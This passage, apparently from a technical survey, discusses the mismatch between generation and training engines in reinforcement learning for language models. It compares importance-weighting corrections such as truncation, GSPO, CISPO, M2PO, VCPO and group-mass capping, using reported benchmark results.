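| 99th percentile | 0.336 | 1.055 |
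| 99.9th percentile | 0.693 | 2.044 |
| Largest | 2.13 | 19.38 |
| Share of tokens above 1 | 0.028% | 1.13% |

Log-odds are convenient because the typical size of ε hardly depends on how probable the token is. The importance ratio does depend on it, and extreme ratios occur mostly on improbable tokens. If p is the training engine's probability, the ratio is p + (1 − p)e^ε. With ε = 1, the ratio is 1.02 for a token with p = 0.99 and 2.37 for one with p = 0.2.

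Large differences between the engines' scores are more common when the engines choose different experts. Yu and colleagues also compared the scores for many candidate tokens at each position. Where the engines chose the same experts in every layer, 4.5% of these scores differed by more than 0.5. Where they disagreed in seven or more layers, 18.5% did. Agreement at the current position doesn't remove the problem, since the figure for the model without experts was only 0.003%. Earlier disagreements may carry over through the context, but almost every token had some in its past, so Yu and colleagues could not separate their effect from that of disagreement at the current position.

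### What the mismatch does to training

Testing whether these gaps do any harm requires a run without them. *Diagnosing Training-Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning via a Zero-Mismatch Reference* introduces VeXact, a generation engine that uses the trainer's model code and kernels and fixes the order of every sum, so its probabilities match the trainer's bit for bit. The experiments compare VeXact with vLLM, a standard generation engine, in otherwise identical runs.

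The first comparison used REINFORCE with one update per batch, which rules out lag. With vLLM, a 30-billion-parameter mixture-of-experts model improved until step 280, after which its validation reward fell from 0.293 to 0.067. With VeXact it kept improving and reached 0.534.

GRPO uses the old policy's probabilities in its ratio, and the trainer can either recompute them or reuse the ones that the generator recorded. Both options failed with vLLM in runs with Qwen3-1.7B. When the trainer recomputed the probabilities, the training reward fell from 0.87 to 0.40 within 650 steps, partially recovered, and then collapsed to almost zero about 1,000 steps later. When it reused the recorded ones, the reward declined to about 0.4. With VeXact, the reward stayed at about 0.93.

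Recomputing the probabilities fails because the ratio then refers to a policy that didn't write the answers. Using the recorded probabilities fixes the ratio, but the gradient still comes from the training engine, and a step that helps there may not help in the generator. To check this, the study rescored tokens after each of the first 10 updates. With vLLM, 17.3% of the token probabilities had moved in the wrong direction for their advantage, and with VeXact none had. The zero is surprising because tokens share weights, so an update for one usually affects others. I would want to see this count repeated.

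Routine monitoring can also miss the failure. With recomputation, the KL divergence between the current policy and the recomputed old one stayed close to the VeXact level for 700 steps while the reward was already falling. The training engine computes the probabilities for both policies, so this KL doesn't measure the mismatch between the generator and the trainer.

### Truncated weights between the engines

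Yao and colleagues proposed multiplying each token's term in the objective by

min(π(yₜ)/μ(yₜ), C),

with both probabilities taken at the weights that generated the answer. The cap C accepts some bias so that a few extreme tokens can't dominate the update. PPO's own ratio usually compares new weights with old ones inside the training engine, so it doesn't do this job.

The correction helps most where the gap is large. Yao and colleagues report that it improved training for a 32-billion-parameter model on hard mathematics but did not always help a 1.5-billion-parameter model, which had a smaller gap. With the correction, 8-bit generation matched BF16 generation for the larger model.

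Truncated token weights don't always prevent collapse. Qi, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Defeating the Training-Inference Mismatch via FP16*, kept only the mathematics problems that a 1.5-billion-parameter model solved in 20–80% of attempts, so a sound algorithm should approach 100%. Plain GRPO in BF16 peaked at 73% in one training library and 84% in another before it collapsed. Truncated token weights raised the peaks to 82% and 88%, but both runs still collapsed. A method from Liu, Li and colleagues (2025), in *When Speed Kills Stability*, weights each answer as a whole and drops those with extreme ratios. It stayed stable and reached 95%, though it learned slowly.

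Combining token-level and answer-level corrections worked best in the zero-mismatch study. A run that capped token weights at 2 and also rejected answers with a large accumulated gap stayed close to the VeXact run.

Yu and colleagues object that a fixed cap acts mainly on improbable tokens, even where the engines disagree no more than usual. Their alternative, calibrated importance sampling, sets the cap at 1 + λ(1 − p), which tightens as the token becomes more probable. They trained three mixture-of-experts models on grade-school mathematics and averaged accuracy over five benchmarks and three seeds:

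| Average accuracy (%) | Qwen1.5-MoE-A2.7B | DeepSeek-V2-Lite | Qwen3-30B-A3B |
|---|---|---|---|
| No correction | 30.99 | 35.83 | 68.26 |
| Exact token weights | 32.48 | 35.47 | 68.72 |
| Truncated token weights | 31.40 | 36.02 | 69.14 |
| FP16 in both engines | 31.02 | 36.07 | 68.53 |
| Calibrated weights | 34.78 | 37.16 | 69.88 |

The calibrated cap came first on all three models, but a simpler rule, IcePop, came within a point of it each time. IcePop ignores tokens whose ratio falls outside a fixed interval.

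### Making the engines compute the same numbers

FP16, another 16-bit format, covers a narrower range of values than BF16 but spaces them eight times more finely. Qi and colleagues switched both engines to FP16, which made the gap over whole answers about 24 times smaller. Training accuracy on their filtered problems reached 99%, and the differences between algorithms almost disappeared. Training was also stable when they kept BF16 in the trainer and generated in 32 bits, but generation took nearly three times as long.

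FP16 has worked less well for others. It barely changed accuracy in Yu and colleagues' runs, although Qi and colleagues had found clear gains on a mixture-of-experts model too. *QaRL* (Gu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports that keeping the trainer's main copy of the weights in FP16 produced invalid gradients, even with the usual rescaling to compensate for FP16's narrow range.

Expert-choice replay deals with the ranking problem by recording which experts each token used in the generator and sending the token to the same ones in the trainer, as in the synchronous stage of Instella-MoE. This removes the jumps between sub-networks but leaves ordinary rounding differences. Measurements by Yu and colleagues suggest that replay should shorten the tail considerably, but they didn't force the engines onto the same routes, so the size of the benefit remains unclear.

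Bitwise-identical kernels, as in VeXact, remove the whole gap between generator and trainer. Gu and colleagues put the average slowdown from this at about twofold, and they accept approximate agreement instead. Their trainer runs its forward pass in the generator's low-bit arithmetic and applies the gradients to a BF16 copy of the weights. For a 30-billion-parameter model, average mathematics scores were 45.7 with only the generator quantised, 51.2 with their method and 52.1 with BF16 throughout. Their method trained 1.3 times faster than BF16. They also added a new clipping rule, which may account for part of the gain.

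### Training the generator's policy instead

Users get their answers from a generation engine, so its policy, μ, is arguably the one that training should improve. Qi and colleagues point out that the best model weights under the training engine may not be the best under the generation engine. Importance weights don't help with this, because they correct the gradient towards the training engine's policy.

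Aghajohari, Chitsaz and colleagues (2026), in *Sampler Replay*, therefore treat the trainer as a way of estimating the generator's gradient, which the generation engine can't compute. They save the generator's hidden states (the intermediate results of its layers), its token scores and its expert choices, and insert them into the trainer's forward pass. A hidden state h becomes

h_trainer + stopgrad(h_generator − h_trainer),

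where stopgrad makes backpropagation treat the bracket as a constant. The value is the generator's, but the gradient flows through the trainer.

Most tests of replay used heavily quantised generators. Some added a weighting that counts tokens less when their hidden states differ greatly between the generator and the trainer. On Sokoban, a box-pushing puzzle, replay with this weighting solved 55.9% of validation puzzles after 600 training steps. Score centering, a rival method that subtracts the average drift caused by the mismatch, solved 45.6%. On a 30-billion-parameter mixture-of-experts model, replay collapsed without the weighting and only equalled score centering with it. Adding truncated weights to score centering stopped that model from learning at all, so these corrections can't always be combined.

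Storage could also be a problem. Saving 36 layers of 2,560 numbers at 16 bits takes about 184 kilobytes per token, or 1.5 gigabytes for an 8,000-token answer. For an ordinary BF16 generator, I would try the simpler remedies first.

### A numerical fault or an optimisation problem

Qi and colleagues call floating-point precision the root cause of the mismatch. Their main evidence is that changing only the number format stabilised training across several algorithms and model families, and in two software libraries. The VeXact comparison supports their claim, since it changed only the generation engine.

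Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) disagree in *Beyond Precision*. They trained Qwen3-4B-Base with one update per batch and saw the mismatch grow with the size and noisiness of the gradients, until accuracy collapsed around step 300. Cutting the learning rate from 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻⁷ suppressed the mismatch without any change to the arithmetic. Switching to FP16 didn't prevent the collapse.

Their remedy is to reduce the learning rate during training, using a jump in answer length as a warning. Average length jumped from about 1,000 tokens to more than 3,000 at around step 100. They multiply the step of the jump by about 1.8 and halve the learning rate each time that many steps pass, until it reaches a tenth of its starting value. This stabilised both the 4-billion- and 8-billion-parameter models, including the FP16 run. The factor of 1.8 comes from only those two models, and on the smaller one, halving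 every 250 steps instead of every 204 failed.

Zhang and colleagues prove that the gradient error is at most a constant times the square of the answer length, so tripling the length multiplies the bound by nine. The actual error may grow more slowly.

The two explanations are compatible. Rounding creates the mismatch, and the current weights determine how much the network amplifies it. Qi and colleagues also saw the mismatch grow before their unstable runs collapsed, and they suspect that something in the optimisation causes the growth. But bitwise-identical kernels eliminate the mismatch at any learning rate, so smaller steps can't be the only way to control it.

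It is harder to tell whether the mismatch caused the collapse that Zhang and colleagues observed. Smaller steps can stabilize a run whatever made it unstable, and they had no run with identical engines for comparison. VeXact provides that control, but for different models and settings. Repeating the 4-billion-parameter run with VeXact at the original learning rate would settle much of the dispute. Until then, a team has good reason to reduce the numerical gap and to be ready to lower the learning rate if training becomes unstable.

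### A test with the weights held fixed

A team can measure its own mismatch without training anything:

1. Freeze a checkpoint and load it into both engines, with the precision, GPU layout and batch sizes of the real run.
2. Generate a few hundred answers and save the log-probability of every sampled token. Make sure that these are the probabilities the engine sampled from. Yao and colleagues had to patch vLLM in 2025 to get them. Qi and colleagues made the engines comparable by sampling at temperature 1 without top-p, a setting that discards improbable tokens.
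3. Feed the same tokens through the training engine and calculate δ for each.
4. Report the mean of |δ|. Separately, report its 99.9th percentile, its maximum and the share of tokens above 1. Add up δ over each answer as well, because small gaps accumulate.

The average gap can hide a serious tail, so the two need to be checked separately. Suppose 999,900 tokens out of a million have a gap of 0.01 and the other 100 have a gap of 5. The mean is 0.0105, barely above the 0.01 it would be without those 100 tokens, yet each of them has an importance ratio of about 148 or 1/148. A high average suggests a cause that affects every token, such as quantisation or a different temperature setting. If only the tail is large and the model is a mixture of experts, a likely cause is that the two engines chose different experts. Recording both engines' choices will confirm this or rule it out.

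Logs from a live run can't replace this test if the generator's weights are old, because the logs then combine the effects of lag and mismatch. They are still useful for spotting changes, and Swift's *Training Inference Mismatch* documents a setting that records the relevant statistics without applying a correction. The test is quick enough to repeat at later checkpoints, when the gap may have grown. Yu and colleagues compared their engines at 6,000 positions in each of two models in about eight minutes on four GPUs.

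## Reweighting old rollouts with importance ratios

Once a system logs the generator's probability for every token, the learner can weight old rollouts to stand in for fresh ones. The exact weights are easy to derive, but their variance grows so quickly with answer length that long reasoning runs can't use them unmodified. Practical methods cap, drop or average the weights, which makes updates steadier but adds some bias.

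### The exact weight for an answer

The REINFORCE gradient is an average over the current policy's answers. If the answers came from μ instead, the importance-sampling identity adds a weight w:

∇J = E over μ of w(x, y) A(x, y) ∇log π(y | x),

where A is the advantage.

Both policies write one token at a time, so the weight of an answer with n tokens is a product of token ratios:

w = ρ₁ × ρ₂ × … × ρₙ, with ρₜ = π(yₜ | x, y₁…yₜ₋₁) / μ(yₜ | x, y₁…yₜ₋₁).

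The formula also applies to agents that call tools. Li (2025), in *Mathematical Formulations of Rollout Correction Methods in verl*, shows that the probability of each tool result appears in both the numerator and the denominator and cancels, so the ratio depends only on the probabilities of the model's own tokens. The cancellation assumes that the tools still behave as they did when the generator called them.

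The weight w depends on the current policy, but the learner must treat it as a constant when differentiating w log π. The derivation takes the gradient before changing the sampling distribution, so w only sets how much each sample counts. Differentiating through w as well adds the term log π ∇w, which is not part of the gradient of J. Differentiating wA directly is safe because ∇w = w ∇log π, and PPO's objective has this form.

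### How variance grows with length

Suppose the log-ratios of the tokens are independent and normal with a standard deviation of 0.02, so that a typical token's probability has changed by about 2%. A mean of −0.0002 makes the weights average 1. The log-weight of an n-token answer then has a variance of 0.0004n, the average squared weight is e^(0.0004n), and the effective sample size is the batch size times e^(−0.0004n).

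| Answer length (tokens) | Standard deviation of log w | Effective share of the batch | A batch of 512 is worth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.2 | 96% | 492 |
| 1,000 | 0.63 | 67% | 343 |
| 10,000 | 2 | 2% | 9 |

At 10,000 tokens, about 2.3% of the answers carry half of the total weight. Doubling the per-token standard deviation from 0.02 to 0.04 has the same effect as quadrupling the length, so the effective sample size for 1,000-token answers drops from 67% to 20% of the number sampled. Real ratios are usually worse, because their logarithms have heavier tails than a normal distribution and an update that changes the model's style can shift the ratios of many tokens in an answer in the same direction.

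*Stable Asynchrony* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports such a collapse in Qwen2.5-7B, trained on competition mathematics with data 10 updates old. The effective share shrank first, then the KL divergence between generator and learner shot up and accuracy dropped sharply. Capping every answer's weight at 8 did not prevent this. Runs on grade-school mathematics and arithmetic puzzles failed in the same order, which makes the effective share a useful warning sign, though the order alone doesn't prove that the shrinking share caused the collapse.

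### Weighting each token separately

A common compromise gives each token only its own ratio:

E over μ of Σ ρₜ Aₜ ∇log π(yₜ | x, y₁…yₜ₋₁).

In the example above, the effective share is then 99.96% at any length. But this introduces a bias, because ρₜ corrects the choice of the next token given the prefix but not how often the prefix occurs.

Suppose the old policy starts 10% of its answers by splitting the problem into cases, the new policy starts 50% that way, and both continue identically after that. Every later token then has a ratio of 1, so the learner trains on the continuations in their old proportions. Exact weights would multiply the continuations that follow a case split by 5 and the others by 5/9. Li puts the bias on the order of n²Δ, where n is the answer's length and Δ is the largest divergence between the policies at any token. For the same Δ, an answer ten times as long can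 therefore have a hundred times the bias.

*Rethinking Importance Sampling in LLM Policy Optimization* (2026) proposes weighting token t by the product ρ₁ × … × ρₜ, which corrects for the difference between the old and current policies' probabilities of producing the text through token t and omits later ratios. The paper describes this estimator as unbiased and less noisy than the full product, but it is unbiased only if the advantage is already correct for the current policy. With a single reward at the end of the answer, the text after token t still comes from the old policy, and the prefix weight does not correct for this.

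### Truncating, masking and averaging

In the table, C is a cap and ε a margin around 1.

| Method | Weight | Bias | Variance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact | w | None | Grows exponentially with length |
| Truncation | min(w, C) or min(ρₜ, C) | Undercounts the samples with the largest ratios | Average squared weight is at most C |
| Masking | w or ρₜ up to C, and 0 above it | Removes those samples altogether | Average squared weight is at most C |
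| GSPO | s = w^(1/n), with a clip on s | Barely corrects long answers | Very small |
| CISPO | ρₜ, clipped to the range 1 − ε₁ to 1 + ε₂ | Ignores the prefix and undercounts large ratios | Bounded by the clip |

Token-level truncation and masking also don't account for the prefix. For whole answers in the normal example, only about 2% of 10,000-token answers have weights above a cap of 8. Truncating those weights removes 32% of the total weight and raises the effective share from 2% to 17%. Masking those answers removes 48% of the total weight and raises the effective share to 20%. At 1,000 tokens, the cap would almost never apply. Li recommends truncation where the extreme samples contain real signal and masking where they may be corrupted.

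A fixed cap on the weight of a whole answer is also biased against long answers. As Li points out, an average token ratio of 1.1 gives a weight of 2.6 after 10 tokens and about 13,780 after 100. A cap between these two weights would keep the short answer and reject the long one, although both have drifted equally far per token.

Group sequence policy optimisation (GSPO), from Alibaba's Qwen team, avoids this by taking the geometric mean of the token ratios, s = w^(1/n), and clipping the answer as a whole. *HISPO* (2026) writes out the gradient for an unclipped answer,

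s × A × (1/n) Σ ∇log π(yₜ | x, y₁…yₜ₋₁),

in which every token has the same factor. This factor is a good measure of average drift, but it is hardly a correction. In the 10,000-token example, an answer with an exact weight of 55 has s = 1.0004. In Li's guide, the geometric mean serves only to reject answers, with typical limits of 0.999 and 1.001.

Yao and colleagues, who derived group-relative REINFORCE without assuming fresh data, tested whether the factor s matters. They trained a 30-billion-parameter mixture-of-experts model with GSPO's clip, once with s in the gradient and once without, and the two learning curves mostly overlapped. They call the evidence preliminary, but it makes sense because multiplying by a number that close to 1 can't change the gradient much, so any benefit probably comes from the clip.

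GSPO worked well for Qwen. On a model of the same size, it learned more efficiently than GRPO even though it clipped about a hundred times as many tokens. It also converged without expert-choice replay, which GRPO needed. However, the comparison included no other methods.

Clipped importance sampling policy optimisation (CISPO) was designed to address the opposite complaint, that clipping discards too many tokens' gradients. *MiniMax-M1* (2025), a report on a 456-billion-parameter reasoning model, traces poor results with GRPO to words such as "However" and "Wait", which often mark a turn in the reasoning and which the base model rarely used. Each batch was used for 16 updates, and the first raised the probability of these words so much that clipping excluded them from the other 15. CISPO instead clips the importance weight and treats it as a constant, so every token still contributes a gradient.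 In practice, MiniMax set only an upper limit on the weight.

The controlled test of CISPO used one 32-billion-parameter model and one benchmark, the 2024 AIME mathematics competition. CISPO matched DAPO, a GRPO variant with a higher upper clipping limit, in half the training steps. Lambert describes a related method, TOPR, that sets weights for whole answers, leaving those with positive rewards unweighted and capping the weights of those with negative rewards at 1.

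### What PPO's clip does

PPO's clip looks like truncation, but it has a different purpose. For each token, PPO maximises

min(ρA, clip(ρ, 1 − ε, 1 + ε) A),

typically with ε = 0.2. Take a token with an advantage of +1. If its ratio is 1.5, the two terms are 1.5 and 1.2. The smaller is 1.2, a constant, so the gradient is zero. If the ratio is 0.5, the terms are 0.5 and 0.8. The smaller is now 0.5, which still depends on the policy, so the learner goes on raising the token's probability.

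This is sensible as a limit on an update. The policy has already raised the probability of the first token far enough, but it has lowered the probability of the second, which was a good token, and should raise it again. It would be backwards as a correction to the data, because a ratio of 1.5 means that the old data contain too few examples of the token. Each example should count one and a half times, but PPO gives it no weight in the gradient.

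When the advantage is negative, the clip applies to low ratios instead of high ones. A ratio of 0.5 gives no gradient, and a ratio of 1.5 gives a weight of 1.5. The weight grows without limit as the ratio rises, and *Asynchronous LLM Post-Training* identifies this as the reason ordinary GRPO has no useful bound on its gradient noise.

On stale data, a token can have a ratio of 1.5 before the first update on its batch, because earlier updates on other prompts changed the token's probability. The learner then never uses that token, even though no update on this batch has moved the policy too far.

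*Stale but Stable* adds that the clip checks only the sampled token's ratio. If every token in the vocabulary had a ratio within ε of 1, the total variation distance between the two policies at that position would be at most ε/2. But the ratios of the thousands of other tokens can fall outside that range even when the sampled token's ratio is within it.

### Three policies instead of two

Ordinary PPO uses the old policy both to correct the data and to limit the update. Decoupled PPO, which *Batch size-invariance for policy optimization* (2021) introduced, gives the two jobs to different policies:

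- The behaviour policy μ wrote the data.
- The proximal policy πₚ is a recent copy of the learner and the anchor for the clip.
- The current policy π is the one being updated.

The objective for a token is

(πₚ/μ) × min((π/πₚ) A, clip(π/πₚ, 1 − ε, 1 + ε) A).

Suppose a token with a positive advantage had a probability of 0.20 when the generator wrote it, 0.30 when training on the batch began, and 0.33 now. Ordinary PPO computes a ratio of 0.33/0.20 = 1.65, which is above the clip limit, so the token gets no gradient. Decoupled PPO splits this ratio into a correction of 0.30/0.20 = 1.5 and a clip ratio of 0.33/0.30 = 1.1. The clip ratio is within its limits, so the token counts with a weight of 1.5 × 1.1 = 1.65, which is the full ratio between its current probability and its probability under the generator.

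The 2021 paper tested this by running PPO on data from several iterations earlier. Performance degraded quickly unless the proximal policy was separate from the behaviour policy. The age of the proximal policy matters for controlling the size of an update, but whether that policy also generated the data does not.

Decoupling needs an extra forward pass over every answer to compute πₚ. The veRL library has a faster mode that uses the behaviour policy as πₚ, but this brings back the problem with stale tokens if the learner keeps PPO's clip. Decoupled PPO usually weights each token separately, so the bias from the prefix remains with or without this mode.

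### When the old probabilities are missing

An asynchronous system has two reasons for a ratio to differ from 1, lag and the disagreement between engines. Guan, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Missing Old Logits in Asynchronous Agentic RL*, split the ratio accordingly:

π/μ_old = (π_old/μ_old) × (π/π_old).

Here μ_old and π_old are the probabilities that the generation engine and the training engine compute with the same old weights. The first factor measures only the disagreement between the engines, and strict upper and lower limits suit it. The second measures only the effect of weight changes since the rollout, and PPO's one-sided clip is applied to it.

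π_old is hard to compute because the trainer has often discarded the weights that produced an answer by the time it reaches the learner. An answer whose generation spanned two updates needs three versions of the weights. If the trainer substitutes newer weights, the first factor also includes the policy's change since the answer was generated. Suppose the engines differ by 5% on a token whose probability has since doubled. The first factor is then 2.1, so a mask with a limit of 2 drops the token even though the engines nearly agree.

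Guan and colleagues describe three ways to get the exact old probabilities. The system can keep snapshots of old weights and reload them, which takes memory and time. It can run a separate model that computes the old probabilities while the learner trains, which takes extra GPUs. Or it can pause generation before each update and compute probabilities for the unfinished answers with the weights it is about to replace, which leaves the generators idle.

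One way to save compute is to choose a proximal probability between the behaviour policy's and the current policy's. Guan and colleagues prove that this is equivalent to an ordinary clip with different limits. For example, if the proximal probability is the average (μ + π)/2, limits of 0.8 and 1.2 on the second factor amount to limits of 0.67 and 1.5 on the whole ratio. They prefer to use a moving average of the learner's weights as the proximal policy. This is a real policy, although not the old one, and they report that it improves training speed and performance.

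### M2PO: masking as few tokens as possible

Zheng, Zhao and Chen (2026), in *Prosperity Before Collapse*, tested how old data can be before it stops being useful. They stored each rollout for 256 updates, then trained on it once. For the first 256 updates, they trained on answers from the base model. GRPO with its usual clip learned slowly and ended with accuracy well below that of a run on fresh data. When they removed the clip, accuracy rose far above that of the clipped run and sometimes matched that of the fresh-data run, until training collapsed.

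They conclude that the stale answers still held the information and that clipping discarded it. In a sample of 90 million training tokens, the ratios furthest from 1 tended to occur where the model was least certain what to write next. The words GRPO clipped most often included "First", "Thus" and "verify".

Their method, second-moment trust policy optimisation (M2PO), removes only as many tokens as it must. It computes

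M₂ = average of (log ρₜ)²

over the tokens that PPO's clip could affect, meaning those with a positive advantage and a ratio above 1, or a negative advantage and a ratio below 1. If M₂ exceeds 0.04, it drops the token with the largest value and recomputes, until the average is low enough. Squaring prevents cancellation: log-ratios of +1 and −1 average to zero in the usual estimate of KL divergence but give an M₂ of 1.

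If 990 tokens have a log-ratio of 0.1 and 10 have a log-ratio of 2, M₂ is 0.0499. Dropping three of the ten lowers it to 0.038, which is low enough for the other seven to stay, each with a ratio of 7.4. PPO's clip at 1.2 would have zeroed the gradient from all ten if their advantages were positive. A large number of tokens with small log-ratios can therefore keep M₂ low enough for a few extreme tokens to remain, which is a weakness of the method.

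The results below are averages over eight mathematics benchmarks:

| Average accuracy (%) | GRPO, fresh data | GRPO, 256 updates old | GSPO, 256 updates old | M2PO, 256 updates old |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | 25.2 | 22.5 | 22.6 | 25.3 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 49.3 | 45.7 | 44.7 | 48.8 |
| Qwen3-Base-1.7B | 33.0 | 30.4 | 30.1 | 36.6 |
| Qwen3-Base-4B | 50.7 | 40.1 | 43.2 | 51.3 |
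| Qwen3-Base-8B | 53.6 | 46.7 | – | 55.1 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 51.6 | 47.0 | – | 52.6 |

M2PO either beat GRPO trained on fresh rollouts or came within half a point of it on all six models, using the same threshold throughout. On the largest model, it reduced the share of clipped tokens from 1.22% to 0.06%. A run on programming problems gave similar results.

Stale data can hardly be better than fresh data, so the 3.6-point gain on the 1.7-billion-parameter model probably comes from the change of algorithm. The table has no run of M2PO on fresh data, which would show how much staleness itself lowers the score. Zheng and colleagues also report each run's best checkpoint, chosen by its average on these same benchmarks, so a run that peaks and then declines looks better than its final checkpoint would. They tried CISPO, TOPR and AReaL's version of decoupled PPO only on the 3-billion-parameter Llama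 model, at the settings recommended in each method's paper. Training broke down early with most of these methods, but those settings weren't chosen for data 256 updates old.

### VCPO: smaller steps when few answers count

Huang and colleagues keep the weights of whole answers, truncated at 8, and adapt the rest of the update to how noisy they are. Their method, variance controlled policy optimisation (VCPO), multiplies the learning rate by

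√(effective share of this batch / effective share of an on-policy batch).

If the share falls from its usual 0.9 to 0.1, the learning rate drops to a third, which is the square root of 0.1/0.9. The square root comes from a common rule for the Adam optimiser that the learning rate should scale with the square root of the batch size. VCPO computes the share from the untruncated weights, so truncation doesn't mask a fall in the share.

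The second part is a baseline that minimises the variance of the weighted gradient,

b = Σ wᵢ²‖gᵢ‖²Rᵢ / Σ wᵢ²‖gᵢ‖²,

where Rᵢ is an answer's reward and gᵢ = ∇log π(yᵢ | x). Suppose one correct answer has a weight of 5, nine wrong ones have a weight of 0.5, and all gradients are equally long. The usual baseline is the mean reward, 0.1, and the correct answer enters the update with a factor of 5 × 0.9 = 4.5. The new baseline is 0.92, and the factor falls to 0.41. A dominant answer thus largely cancels itself. This isn't free of bias, because a baseline must not depend on the answer it applies to, and here one answer almost determines it.

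In three tasks, VCPO roughly matched or beat a synchronous run. With data 10 updates old, it scored 71.6% on Math500 in 93 GPU-hours, while the synchronous run scored 72.0% in 134. On arithmetic puzzles, also with data 10 updates old, it scored 41.9% against 38.4%. In a long task with tool calls and data 2 updates old, it scored 27.8% on AIME 2025 in 169 GPU-hours, while the synchronous run scored 26.7% in 420. Part of that difference in GPU-hours comes from stopping after 220 steps instead of 300. Per step, the synchronous run used about 1.8 times as many GPU-hours. VCPO training also remained stable with data 128 updates old.

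The comparison with other corrections is broader than most. Most alternatives, including truncation and masking, collapsed on grade-school mathematics with a 1.5-billion-parameter model and data 12 updates old, and GSPO didn't reliably prevent collapse. But all the models were dense and had at most 7 billion parameters, so mixture-of-experts models, where the engines disagree more, remain untested.

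### SAT: a tighter clip for the most stale tokens

Where M2PO loosens the clip for tokens with unusual ratios, *Stale but Stable* tightens it. Its staleness-adaptive trust region (SAT) finds the 90th percentile q of |log ρ| in each batch. For tokens beyond q, it multiplies the margin ε by

1 / (1 + (log ρ / q)²),

and only on the side where the ratio has already moved away from 1. With q = 0.05 and ε = 0.2, a token with a log-ratio of 0.1 gets a margin of 0.04. Its ratio of 1.105 now exceeds the upper limit of 1.04, so a positive advantage has no effect, whereas PPO would have gone on raising its probability up to 1.2. Moves back towards the old policy remain possible.

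The experiments used one mixture-of-experts model, Qwen3-30B-A3B-Base. SAT combined with GSPO and expert-choice replay reached 35.8% on AIME 2024 at a configured lag of 1 and 34.8% at a lag of 8. With 30 problems and 8 attempts at each, that difference is two or three answers out of 240. Both figures are the best scores observed, which are weak evidence of stability. For example, in the paper's background experiment, a run at lag 8 without SAT peaked near 34% on the evaluation benchmark, above the lag-1 run's 30%, and then fell to 14%.

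M2PO and SAT may both suit the models on which their developers tested them. Zheng and colleagues used dense models and very old data, so large ratios probably reflected what the policy had learned since the data was generated. In a mixture-of-experts model, more of the large ratios are noise from the engines choosing different experts. Separating the two factors of the ratio, as Guan and colleagues propose, would directly test this explanation.

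### Correcting the returns as well as the weights

All these methods change how much a token counts, but the advantage can also be out of date, because it depends on what the old policy wrote after that token. Suppose a first step leads to a correct answer 30% of the time when the old policy continues and 70% of the time when the new one does. The step's value estimated from old rollouts will be 0.3, even if the learner weights the step itself correctly.

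Two older algorithms, Retrace (2016) and V-trace (2018), deal with this by using a critic. Let Vₜ be the critic's prediction of the final reward just before token t, and let dₜ = rₜ + Vₜ₊₁ − Vₜ be how much token t changes the expected outcome, where rₜ is any reward given at that token. Without discounting, V-trace estimates the return as

vₜ = Vₜ + Σ over j ≥ t of (cₜ × … × cⱼ₋₁) × ρ̄ⱼ × dⱼ,

where each c and ρ̄ is a token ratio, usually capped at 1. V-trace uses the result to train the critic and to compute advantages. Retrace uses a similar product of truncated ratios to estimate the value of each action.

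The product can become very small over a long answer, which is a problem for language models. With the log-ratios from the earlier example, the product of a thousand ratios, each capped at 1, is about 0.0003. A reward at the end of the answer then has almost no effect on the updates to the opening tokens, except through the critic.

*COPC* (coupled off-policy correction; Hu, Zhou and colleagues, October 2026) drops the product and weights each later dⱼ by its own ratio, clipped on both sides. A fully trained critic would predict the new policy's returns if the ratios were unclipped, and the old policy's if they were all set to 1. Clipping gives something in between. For the policy update, COPC also masks tokens whose ratios fall outside an interval.

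Widening the range of ratios allowed in the returns, which corrects them more, improved accuracy when the mask's interval was narrow and reduced it when that interval was wide. Hu and colleagues call a narrow interval "stronger correction" for both the mask and the returns, which is misleading for the returns because an interval of zero width leaves them uncorrected.

| Average accuracy (%) | Mathematics with tools, Qwen3-4B-Instruct | Search, Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct |
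|---|---|---|
| PPO | 43.63 | 37.40 |
| V-trace | 45.35 | 37.80 |
| AReaL's decoupled PPO | 48.26 | 41.80 |
| COPC without return correction | 48.11 | 40.80 |
| COPC | 50.29 | 44.57 |

Correcting the returns, the only difference between the last two rows, added 2.2 points in one task and 3.8 in the other. In the search task, the uncorrected version also degraded sharply late in training. The correction increased step time by only about 1% over asynchronous PPO, and accuracy held up with data 64 updates old. However, each task used a single small model, and the comparison leaves out M2PO and VCPO. The method also needs a critic, which teams that use GRPO don't have.

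### Capping weight by group

*Asynchronous LLM Post-Training*, also from October 2026, starts from a bound on how fast training converges, which depends on the gradient estimate's average squared size and bias. The paper shows that the same upper bound on the average squared size holds for any scheme that keeps the average weight within a group of answers below 1 + ε. Among these schemes, it looks for the one that removes the least weight, because the upper bound on the bias is proportional to the weight removed.

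Group-mass capping multiplies all the weights in a group by the same factor,

min(1, (1 + ε) / average weight in the group).

If a group has eight answers to one prompt, seven with a weight of 0.2 and one with a weight of 8.6, the average weight is 1.25. With ε = 0.2, the average is capped at 1.2, so every weight shrinks by 4%. TIC-GRPO, a competing method, drops every answer with a weight above 1.2, which would remove 86% of the group's total weight. Importance weights average 1 under the old policy, so if they stay bounded, the average exceeds the cap less often in larger groups and the bias from shrinking the weights decreases. Dropping answers based on their individual weights leaves a bias at any group size.

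Scaling all of a group's weights by the same factor doesn't make the group more informative, though. One answer still carries 86% of the weight, and the effective sample size stays at 1.35 answers. Group-mass capping reduces such a group's influence on the batch, much as VCPO reduces the step for a whole batch.

The experiments simulated delays that grew with answer length and averaged about 140 to 160 updates. Accuracy is the average over six mathematics benchmarks with several sampled attempts per problem:

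| Average accuracy (%) | Qwen3-1.7B | Qwen3-4B | Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 21.64 | 28.00 | 36.08 |
| VCPO | 38.82 | 33.58 | 43.62 |
| TIC-GRPO | 37.84 | 51.75 | 57.99 |
| Group-mass capping | 41.47 | 56.20 | 59.62 |

Group-mass capping gains a lot over plain GRPO, but TIC-GRPO achieves most of that gain on every model. When the models always wrote their most probable token, group-mass capping beat TIC-GRPO by 1.3 points on the smallest model and 0.1 on the largest, but trailed it by 0.8 on the middle one. Without any delay, all three methods performed about equally well on the smallest model, so the correction did no harm there on fresh data.

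### Why the rankings disagree

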